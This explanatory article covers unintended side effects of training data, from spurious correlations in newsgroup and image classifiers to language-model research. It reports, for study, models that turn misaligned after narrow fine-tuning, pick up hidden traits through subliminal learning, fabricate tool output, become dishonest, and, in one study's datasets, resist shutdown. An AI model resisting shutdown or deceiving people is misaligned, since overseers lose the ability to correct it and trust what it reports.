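# Finding and fixing the unintended effects of training data after a model has been trained

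## What dataset side effects are

A dataset side effect is a behaviour that a model learns from its training data but that its developers neither intended nor foresaw. A model meant to sort documents by topic may instead sort them by author. A chatbot may answer an ordinary question with code because the question contains long words. Such effects are hard to see in the data before training and can go undetected in the usual tests, so developers often discover them only when someone examines the trained model closely or uses it. Research on finding and fixing them began with small text and image classifiers and now extends to large language models.

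### How a model gets its behaviour from data

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its builders choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and fit those numbers to examples whose correct labels they know, rather than writing rules by hand. In each of many training steps, the program labels some of the examples, a loss function turns its errors into a single number, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that number. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the loss *L*(*X*, *Y*; θ) small, where *X* is the training inputs and *Y* is their labels. The trained model then computes *y* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) for each new input *x*.

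This procedure doesn't use the reason an example has its label, so the model can learn any pattern that lowers the loss. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with a classifier for birds and dogs. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, trained the model, and then gave it skies and bamboo forests with no animals. It still returned the matching label 97% of the time. The link between sky and "bird" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not the reason for the label.

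Developers normally check a model on a held-out test set, a portion of the examples that they set aside before training. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on this test, but one that relies on spurious correlations can still do well, because the held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share its accidental patterns. For example, a classifier that looks only at the sky will pass as long as the test birds are in the sky too.

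*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of language model training, starts from pretraining, in which a network reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues a text but does not yet answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to a range of instructions. People then compare answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would favour. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the weights using the comparisons themselves. For tasks with checkable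 results, such as mathematics or programming, a program can assign the reward by testing whether the answer is right.

Companies combine these ingredients. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes supervised training on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward) with signals from various sources. Each ingredient can have its own unintended effects. Demonstrations have a style as well as content, and preferences come from particular people. The engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) lists a narrow population of labelers among the limitations of training on human rankings.

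### Side effects and bugs

Researchers use the term "side effect" slightly differently. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses it for undesired and unexpected behaviour outside the domain of the training data. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 became more dishonest after training on data about business skills. Work on classifiers also counts effects inside the task, such as a topic classifier relying on names. The definition at the start of this section covers both.

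A neighbouring word is "bug". Adebayo and colleagues define a model bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that causes the model to make incorrect predictions or to learn associations that lead to errors. They sort bugs by where the contamination sits:

- Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or their labels, like the sky behind the birds.
- Model contamination is a defect in the parameters. A programming slip that resets some of the weights would be a case.
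- Test-time contamination is a defect in the input that the finished model receives, for instance a picture from a different domain or one that somebody has prepared in a different way.

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) uses this definition in its survey of fifteen studies, the earliest from 2009, in which people repaired language-processing models after seeing explanations of what drove the models' outputs, such as a relevance score for each word. Other researchers had used "bug" only for errors in the program code, or for test errors that were especially damaging or inexplicable. The wider definition suits side effects better because it counts an association that will cause errors later as a bug, even if the model's code is correct and its test score is high.

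Most side effects in classifiers are therefore data contamination bugs. This category fits language models less well, because there is often no single right answer to judge a response against. Reset weights are a bug but not a side effect, because data didn't cause them.

### The 20 Newsgroups collection

Much of the early work used 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of about 18,000 posts from twenty internet discussion groups on subjects from motorcycles to space. The task is to identify which group a post belongs to from its text. The training and test posts are split by date. Five of the fifteen studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey used the dataset because it contains many artifacts, which are irrelevant patterns that happen to correlate with one class.

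The guide to scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, shows these artifacts in a collection of newsgroup posts. An older version, *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, trains a simple word-counting classifier on four of the groups and lists the ten words with the highest weights for each. The list for the atheism group is: "sgi", "livesey", "atheists", "writes", "people", "caltech", "com", "god", "keith" and "edu". Only "atheists" and "god" are obviously connected with atheism, and several of the others are parts of the names and addresses of people who posted at the time. In the current version, *Real world datasets*, the classifier's F-score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) falls from 0.88 on the ordinary test posts to 0.77 when headers, signatures and quoted passages are removed from them.

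Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that some punctuation marks appear more often in one group because of its regular contributors' writing habits. A model can use these marks to predict the class, although they have nothing to do with the topic. Relying on such clues doesn't lower the test score while the test posts come from the same groups and roughly the same period, because the same contributors are still posting.

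Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to distinguish posts in the Christianity newsgroup from posts in the atheism one. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly, but explanations of individual predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The researchers also tested the classifier on web pages, 819 on each subject, and its accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

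Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier on a cleaned copy of the posts, from which they had removed many of the features that do not carry over to web pages. It scored 88.6% on held-out posts, 5.4 points lower than the first classifier, and 69.0% on the web pages, 11.7 points higher. Artifacts therefore account for a good deal of the first classifier's failure on the web pages. The gap that remains could come from artifacts the cleaning missed or from ordinary differences between posts and web pages, which could lower any classifier's accuracy. We cannot tell from these figures how much each contributes.

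### Other sources of side effects

The mechanism that produces these artifacts also produces **social bias** when a pattern correlated with a label concerns a group of people. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) describes a dataset of short biographies used to train a classifier to tell surgeons from nurses. The proportion of men and women differs between the two occupations, so using gender helps the model lower its training loss, and it often misclassifies female surgeons and male nurses.

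**Wrong labels** harm a model more directly. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training samples in their task of telling birds from dogs, test accuracy was 88%, compared with 94% for the normal model.

**Too little data** can lead a model to learn a coincidence as a rule. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on only 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. Because they arranged the coincidence, the experiment does not measure how often small datasets cause this problem. But a larger and less selective collection would probably have contained a few wolves on grass.

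**Distribution shift**, a difference between the training data and the data a model later meets, is slightly different from the others on this list because it mostly exposes a bad association the model had already learned. In clothing reviews, phrases like "my 3 year old son loves this" tend to come from satisfied customers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that a classifier of positive and negative reviews had learned to treat the pattern "my … year old" as a sign of approval, which works fairly well for children's clothes but is of little use for reviews of music or restaurants.

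The last source is **the combination of separately built datasets**, which matters most for language models because their post-training data come from many places. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model whose developers have published all its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in those data, 85% of them in a single dataset of coding problems. Coding problems in formal English are harmless on their own, but in the mixture formal English became a sign that the user wants code, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers an elaborately worded question about something else by writing a program.

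One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets had a similar effect. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of its responses use a Python algebra tool that Tülu 3 can't access. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the tool more often, made up the tool's output, and got more answers wrong.

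A reviewer who checked these datasets one at a time could approve them all, because the misleading pattern appears only when one dataset is compared with the rest. Murray and colleagues give another reason why language models are prone to learning such patterns. Post-training examples show that a behaviour should occur, but they rarely specify the full range of situations in which it should. The model has to infer that range from whatever features the examples happen to share.

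### Weaknesses nobody expected

Some weaknesses are fairly easy to anticipate. Suppose a team is building a detector of abusive language and suspects that its training texts contain more abuse aimed at women than at men. The team can copy each text, swap the gendered words ("she" for "he", "his" for "her") and keep the label. Gender then becomes a much weaker predictor of abuse, so the model is less likely to rely on it. Other precautions include penalising the model during training for using a particular protected characteristic, and asking people to note which words justify a label. All of these precautions require someone to know in advance what to guard against.

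In 2020 Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues wrote that there are "side-effects of suboptimal datasets that cannot be predicted" and that are found only after training, through error analysis, which means examining a model's failures to find what they have in common and what caused them. In their remedy, FIND, people look at what a classifier's internal features respond to and switch off the irrelevant ones. The prominent words for atheism in their newsgroup models included the names Keith, Gregg and Schneider, which a team could hardly have guarded against before knowing they were a problem.

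The claim that side effects "cannot be predicted" is too strong if taken literally, because once somebody has found one, the next team can plan for it. For example, scikit-learn now has an option that strips headers, signatures and quotations from the newsgroup posts as it loads them. But planning for one artifact leaves others in place. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that with the headers removed, their classifier still relied on the names of prolific posters. The claim still describes practice well. Ye and colleagues reported in November 2026 that developers typically catch side effects only after training, and often after deployment, and that the machine-learning researchers they tested barely beat chance at predicting them from the data.

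Repair therefore begins with a finished model. The first step is to find the failure, which for the newsgroup classifier meant trying it on web pages or looking at the words behind its predictions. The second is to trace the failure to its cause in the data, as the count of "Posting" does. The third is to fix it, either by deleting the offending words and retraining or by directly changing the trained model's features, weights or internal activity. When the corrections come from people who have inspected the model's behaviour or workings, researchers call the process human-in-the-loop debugging. The last step is to check that the fault has gone and that nothing else has broken. The choice of test matters as much here as it did at the start, because on held-out newsgroup posts alone the cleaned classifier looks worse than the original.

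## Why side effects are hard to foresee from the data

The first newsgroup classifier scored higher than the second on held-out posts but lower on web pages. Developers who choose models by held-out score will pick the wrong one whenever an artifact in the data predicts the label better than the real subject does. Side effects are even harder to foresee in language models, because training on a narrow subject can change their answers on subjects the data doesn't cover.

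### When the test score favours the wrong rule

Suppose a newsgroup classifier could learn either of two rules. One classifies posts by their topic and is right 90% of the time, wherever the post comes from. The other classifies posts by the names of regular contributors. It is right more often on the newsgroups, where those people write, but on posts from another site it can only guess between the two classes.

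| Rule | Training posts | Held-out posts | Posts from another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Contributors' names | 95% | 95% | 50% |

On 1,000 held-out posts, the name rule makes 50 mistakes and the subject rule makes 100. Training favours the name rule because it gives the lower loss, and a team that compares the two on held-out posts will choose it too. But if a share *q* of the posts given to the finished classifier come from the other site, the name rule's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45*q*, which falls below the subject rule's 0.90 once *q* exceeds one ninth. The held-out test can't reveal this because none of its posts come from the other site.

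D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of case a structural failure, meaning that the best-scoring rule in the training domain has to use the spurious correlation. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have based that judgment on information outside the image, in which case a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the test.

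Underspecification is a slightly different problem. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This would happen in the example if both rules were right on 95% of the held-out posts. Training and testing would then give no reason to prefer either rule, and which one the model learned would depend on choices that nobody expects to matter, such as the random seed (the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples).

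To find out how common this is, they trained models that differed only in such arbitrary choices and gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one kind of behaviour. Models with the same held-out score behaved differently on the stress tests in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A structural failure would have lowered every model's stress-test score by about the same amount.

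This distinction affects whether a failure can be predicted from the data. Every model trained on the inked photographs will tend to use the ink, so a careful enough reader of the data could foresee the failure. But when the procedure is underspecified, the same data are compatible with a good model and a bad one, and reading the data more carefully won't show which will result. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI safety. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their outputs in different ways, so standard tests are not enough to show that a widely used system is safe.

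### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

Training can have wider side effects in a language model than in a topic classifier, because the classifier can only return one of its labels, while the language model can answer any question. In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming (recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes answers that are harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

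Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an assistant completes a piece of code and introduces a security hole that the user did not ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. They then asked the model eight unrelated questions. They also built a control dataset in which the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for an educational purpose, such as teaching a security class. According to the forum post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, this change removed the emergent misalignment completely, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

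Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The size of the effect varies a lot. When Li and colleagues trained Olmo 3.1, an open language model, on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its answers to the eight questions were both coherent and misaligned. They also trained four models on insecure code and tested them on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Another language model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.68.

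Betley and colleagues described a second group of cases in December 2025 under the name weird generalization. Ye and colleagues count six datasets in that work, and one of the side effects was a pro-Israel slant. The best-known dataset consists of outdated bird names, and a model trained on it answers as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Old bird names are not harmful, so a filter for harmful content would remove none of them.

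In subliminal learning, a student model trains on a teacher model's output, such as sequences of numbers, and picks up one of the teacher's traits, such as a preference for an animal. A person reading the numbers could not tell which animal the teacher preferred. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, notes that subliminal learning works best when both models descend from the same base model.

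Details that look unimportant can also change the outcome. Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for instance by making a piece of bad medical advice the return value of a small program. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses. With lengths evened out and the meaning unchanged, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and normal behaviour.

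A dataset's side effects can also depend on the model's earlier training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measures how far a behaviour learned under one opening text, or prefix, spreads beyond that prefix. An earlier round of training made the behaviour spread further in every pair of behaviours tested, even when the two rounds taught different things. A dataset that one team has found harmless may therefore have a side effect in another team's model.

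### Too many possible effects to check

A developer could try to avoid prediction by training a model on each candidate dataset and testing the result. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 5,000 of the 8,704 possible combinations of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). Measuring one failure mode in one model took 200 multiple-choice questions, each asked 20 times. Testing for a fixed list of failure modes can also miss others. Hardly anyone would think in advance to test whether a model answers with a computer program because the question contains the word "elucidate".

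Mixing datasets makes side effects harder to foresee, because an effect can come from a correlation between two datasets. Thirty datasets form 435 pairs, and larger groups and different proportions add more possibilities.

Writing a good test is hard even for a behaviour that developers know about. Ye and colleagues study, among other behaviours, encouraging people to drive after drinking. In their first version of the test, users asked for permission to drive, and a model that reassured everybody about everything did badly. They rewrote the test so that 48 of its 80 prompts concern commutes, road trips or evenings out and do not mention drinking and driving. A model fails these only if it brings up the idea itself. Developers will not have written such prompts for a side effect they do not suspect.

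Summary scores can also hide changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ widely in which behaviours have changed. A low overall rate sometimes hides a large shift in one behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) classes its fixed test sets as a way to measure known risks, and lists adversarial auditing and monitoring during training and use as separate methods.

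### Can experts predict a side effect by reading the data?

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to measure how well anyone could predict those effects. Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 datasets, each of which makes a small language model show one of eight behaviours more often. The behaviours include recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown, favouring academic careers and acting distressed under criticism.

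A typical dataset in the collection has about 150 prompts with responses. Many look like ordinary post-training data, and a language model rated them as natural as samples from Tülu 3's real training set. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly. Other datasets are less convincing, with responses that don't answer their prompts. Three language models read each dataset and tried to pick the resulting behaviour from the list of eight. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets.

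Twenty-five machine-learning researchers, most of them doctoral students or beyond, took part in the human test. Ye and colleagues excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 each looked at eight datasets and chose the behaviour they expected training to produce. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest, which they did in about a third of the trials.

The results depend on what counts as a correct answer. Ye and colleagues originally planned to accept only the behaviour for which they had selected the dataset, which gave a random guess a 12.5% chance of being right. By this standard, the participants were right 21% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 57% of the time. The researchers later found that many datasets induce more than one of the eight behaviours, and decided to accept any that the dataset induced. Under this rule, random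 guesses are right 50% of the time on average, while the participants were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%.

The second set of figures is fairer to a participant who spots a real side effect, but it is harder to interpret. About 67% of the datasets in the study led the trained model to resist shutdown, so a person who chose that answer every time would have outscored the researchers. Most of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% and its 86% comes from this answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that training only made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers. Under the stricter scoring, which avoids this problem, the participants gave about 35 correct answers in 168 trials, modestly more than the 21 expected from guessing.

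Ye and colleagues searched for data with unexpected effects and chose the study's 64 datasets to span a range of difficulty, so the overall accuracy of 63% is not an estimate of how well participants would do on the next dataset a company plans to use. The participants' accuracy fell from 24 points above chance on the datasets that language models found easiest to 5 points above chance on the hardest.

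Much of a dataset's side effect comes from the data rather than the particular model, at least among models of the size tested. If it depended mainly on the model, predicting it from the data would be nearly impossible. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets using one model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on each dataset, the largest with 14 billion. In 72% of cases the behaviour appeared in all five. The share was 85% for speaking as if from the nineteenth century and 55% for drunk driving. It was also lower for the most surprising datasets (53%) than for those whose effect all the language models had predicted (84%), so the side effects that most need predicting also depend most on the model.

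Caution is also warranted because all the datasets are synthetic and tiny by industrial standards, the tests cover only single exchanges, and the behaviours are often infrequent even after training. When Ye and colleagues retrained models on 540 datasets from an enlarged collection, only 66% passed the selection test for their target behaviour again. Some of these side effects are evidently close to the limit of what the tests can detect.

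### Three accounts of why side effects arise

A good theory would help developers know what to look for. The account that has attracted the most attention is **persona selection**, set out by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic in 2026. Pretraining exposes a language model to text by and about many kinds of people, and post-training makes one kind of character more likely to appear in its answers. An assistant that slips security holes into code without saying so resembles a malicious character, who would also give malicious advice about other things. The educational control fits this account well, because the same code is no evidence of malice if the user has asked for the holes in order to teach a class. Researchers have also found internal features of models that correspond to misaligned personas, and adjusting these features raises or lowers misalignment.

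Li and colleagues think this makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. They propose that it is **ordinary data-dependent learning**, in which a model changes most on prompts that resemble its new training data. To test this, they ran the training prompts through the model before the harmful training and recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers for each prompt. They averaged these lists to find the centre of the training data, measured each test prompt's distance from it, and then trained the model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the centre tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering and 0 no relation. Before the harmful training, it was −0.07.

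This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment follows a pattern, but −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues computed the correlation on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best result. Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random token to the end of a question could substantially change how harmful the answers were, and the correlation with distance was then between −0.06 and −0.12. A more complex predictor, fitted to the trained model's own answers, reached 0.53 to 0.75.

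Li and colleagues' argument against personas is weaker. They reasoned that if training gives a model a generally evil character, it should behave like a model instructed to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance in the trained models (an average correlation of −0.75 over four models), while the average correlation in the instructed models was −0.08. But that second average combines very different results, from +0.69 for Gemma 3 to −0.66 for Olmo 3.1, which was about the same as after training. A persona could also appear more readily on prompts that resemble the training data, in which case both accounts would be right. The educational control doesn't settle this either, because it changed the prompts, which Li and colleagues use to measure distance.

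The third account concerns the **geometry of model internals**. Training shifts a model's internal activity in some direction, and any behaviour that lies along that direction changes too, whether or not it appears in the data. Many examples that are each very slightly connected to a trait can add up to a large shift, which would explain how number sequences transmit a preference. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets shifted in nearly the same direction, with similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

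Li and colleagues confirmed this only for datasets that resemble each other. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were essentially unrelated. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%. A single general direction for misalignment therefore looks unlikely. The results are still consistent with the broader geometrical account, which requires only that each dataset push the model in some direction.

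The three accounts lead to different checks. Under persona selection, a reviewer would ask what sort of person might have written the responses. Under Li and colleagues' account, the reviewer would focus on the prompts that most resemble the data. The geometrical account requires measurements inside the model, which someone who has only the dataset can't make.

### How far forecasting has come

It is easier to predict how far a known effect will spread than to discover an unknown one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. Let *p*<sub>in</sub> be the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and *p*<sub>out</sub> the rate on another. They found that

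Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>out</sub>) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>in</sub>),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1). The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects but are roughly the same for different models and training settings.

The slope β determines how much of the behaviour spreads. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers of the network and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and about 26% with a slope of 0.37. Common settings such as the learning rate and the length of training left the slope almost unchanged, so they limited the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour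 the model learned in training.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it on the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophancy. One exception was OLMo 3, which had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The method also requires some models that have already had the training, and a developer has to know which trait to measure.

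Chen and colleagues try to predict a dataset's side effects before training on it. A forecaster receives a description of the model, a dataset and a failure mode, and estimates the probability that training will increase that failure by a meaningful amount. They score forecasts partly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Frontier language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

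GPT-5.6 Sol was close to chance here but succeeded on Ye and colleagues' datasets, where the task was different. Ye and colleagues told the model that a side effect existed and gave it eight to choose from. Chen and colleagues instead asked whether a particular failure would appear at all, which is the question a developer with a new dataset faces. In Chen and colleagues' test set, the failure appeared only about 22% of the time.

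In their own forecaster, a language model first reads samples from the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. A second step rates how consistently the data push towards the failure in question, and how strongly they push towards any of the failures on the list. A simple statistical formula then combines these two ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. The forecaster's AUROC was 0.80 on models and datasets that were not used to fit the formula.

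The forecasts were also reasonably well calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none), was 0.134. Lower is better, and always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four pieces of information without the formula and ranked the cases almost as well, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22%.

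Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. On their multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data added less misalignment than training on the unfiltered data in all four models they trained. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the margins of error overlapped, so the difference may be noise. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, so they don't show whether the method would work for reinforcement learning or for the much larger mixtures that companies use.

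The forecaster can also only predict a failure that someone has already named. To get around this, Chen and colleagues suggest using the rating of how strongly a dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour of any kind as a general warning. They propose to test this by withholding some failure modes during training and checking whether the forecaster still flags the datasets that cause them.

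## Error analysis by hand

Forecasts miss failures nobody has named, so a team also has to read the trained model's mistakes. It looks for systematic errors, which recur across a slice (a subset of the data whose members share a describable property). *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this search with ordinary software testing, where a single wrong output counts as a bug. Trained models always get some inputs wrong, so one mistake means little unless it belongs to a pattern.

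### The procedure

Suppose users report that a chatbot sometimes answers ordinary questions with computer code. A team could investigate in seven steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the chatbot's bad answers. Complaints alone won't do, because people complain about some failures more than others.
2. Read each answer with its question and note in a few words what went wrong, without choosing from a fixed list.
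3. Group similar notes into categories, and define each category precisely enough that another reader would sort the answers the same way.
4. Count the answers in each category.
5. Turn a large or serious category into a hypothesis, such as "the chatbot writes code when the question is formally worded".
6. Collect every formally worded question in the test data, including those the chatbot answered well, and compare its failure rate on them with its failure rate on the rest.
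7. Reword the questions in plain English without changing their meaning, and see whether the code disappears.

Published analyses have often stopped at the fourth step. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers whose authors sorted a language-processing model's errors by hand. They read between 50 and 200 errors per paper, 85.5 on average, which was often less than 5% of the total.

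Samples of this size give only rough counts. If a category makes up 10% of a sample of 85 errors, its share of all errors could plausibly be about 5% to 18%. A failure that accounts for 2% of all errors has only about an even chance of appearing at least twice in such a sample, and a reader can hardly see a pattern in a single case.

Vague definitions make the counts even less reliable. Wu and colleagues asked ten people with experience of question-answering models to reproduce a category from a published analysis, "imprecise answer boundaries". The category covers answers with a few words too many or too few. Everyone worked from the same description, but their groups contained from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One participant accepted answers that were off by up to two words at either end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer. The participants didn't notice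 the ambiguity, and on average they rated the accuracy of their own versions 4.8 out of 5.

### Why errors alone mislead

Counting errors tells a team how common a property is among the failures. What it needs to know is how common failures are among inputs with that property. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(error | X) = P(X | error) × P(error) / P(X).

A type of question can account for most of a model's errors even when the model does better on it than on other questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of which mention a person, and gets 100 wrong. If 60 of those errors are on questions that mention a person, the model's error rate is 8.6% on those questions (60 of 700) and 13.3% on the rest (40 of 300).

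Wu and colleagues found a real case in BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it selected the arranger of the 1996 version, whom the passage also mentions. Four of the ten participants had independently suspected that such distractors were a general weakness, where the model selects a person, as the question requires, but the wrong one. The errors seem to support this, since 192 of them (5.7%) fit the description.

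Wu and colleagues' tool, Errudite, lets a user write a description like this as a precise query and run it on the whole dataset. BiDAF gave the exact answer to 68% of all questions. It was right on 80% of questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or a date, and on 79% of the subset where the passage also contains a distractor. Distractors therefore make little difference to its accuracy. BiDAF was right 88% of the time when it chose an entity of the right type, but that figure is bound to be high because every correct answer has the right type.

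Finally, Wu and colleagues changed only the suspected cause, replacing the wrongly chosen entity in each of the 192 passages with "#". The model then gave the correct answer in 48% of cases. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, nearly always a different distractor, and in 23% it still selected the same place, which now contained only "#". Distractors do cause many of these errors, but completely eliminating this weakness would remove less than 6% of BiDAF's mistakes.

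A test like this isolates a cause only if the edit changes nothing else, and a "#" in the middle of a sentence may itself disrupt a model's response. A team can also run the test in reverse by adding the suspected cause, as Murray and colleagues did when they put LaTeX into ordinary mathematics questions.

Participants in the Errudite study reported about two findings each in a 90-minute session, and several gave up the distractor hypothesis. They rated discovery as much easier with the tool, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much they would have found without the tool. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes a simpler way to include successes in the analysis, using a table with one row for every test item that records a 1 or 0 for each suspected feature and the model's score. A team can then compare a new model on the same features without rereading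 its outputs.

### Slices that look bad by chance

Anyone who inspects enough slices will find a bad one, even if the model has no systematic errors. Suppose a model gets 10% of all inputs wrong, and a slice of 40 contains 10 errors instead of the average 4. If errors fell at random, the probability of 10 or more would be

P = Σ<sub>k=10</sub><sup>40</sup> C(40, k) × 0.1<sup>k</sup> × 0.9<sup>40−k</sup> ≈ 0.005,

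where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 40. For a slice chosen in advance, this is strong evidence of a weakness. But a team that has inspected 200 slices of this size should expect about one of them to look this bad by luck (200 × 0.005 = 1). If the slices don't overlap, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The 200 must include every slice the team looked at, even those it dismissed at a glance.

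The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of slices. With 200 slices, the threshold becomes 0.00025, and a slice of 40 examples needs 13 errors to meet it. Most real weaknesses then go unnoticed. For example, a slice with a true error rate of 25% would reach 13 errors only 18% of the time.

Collecting new data is a better remedy. The team uses the first 40 items only to form a hypothesis, then tests it on 40 new items from the same slice. Because this is one test instead of 200, the ordinary threshold applies, and 8 errors are enough to meet it. A slice with a true error rate of 25% reaches 8 errors 82% of the time, while an ordinary slice that had looked bad by chance does so about 4% of the time. The new sample also gives a less biased estimate of the error rate, because a slice chosen for its bad score usually looks worse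 in the first sample than it is.

A team that judges many groups at once can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) did this in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* when they counted how many groups of tests a repair had fixed or broken.

### Behavioural test suites

Errudite searches existing data, so it can't reveal a weakness on inputs that the data don't contain. CheckList, introduced by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, has people write new inputs instead. They fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three kinds of test:

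- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. A classifier of positive and negative reviews should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city in a message to an airline, and the output should stay the same.
- A directional expectation test adds something with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" should not make the output more positive.

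Templates with blanks turn one idea into hundreds of cases. The second and third kinds of test need no labelled data, because they only compare the model's outputs before and after a change.

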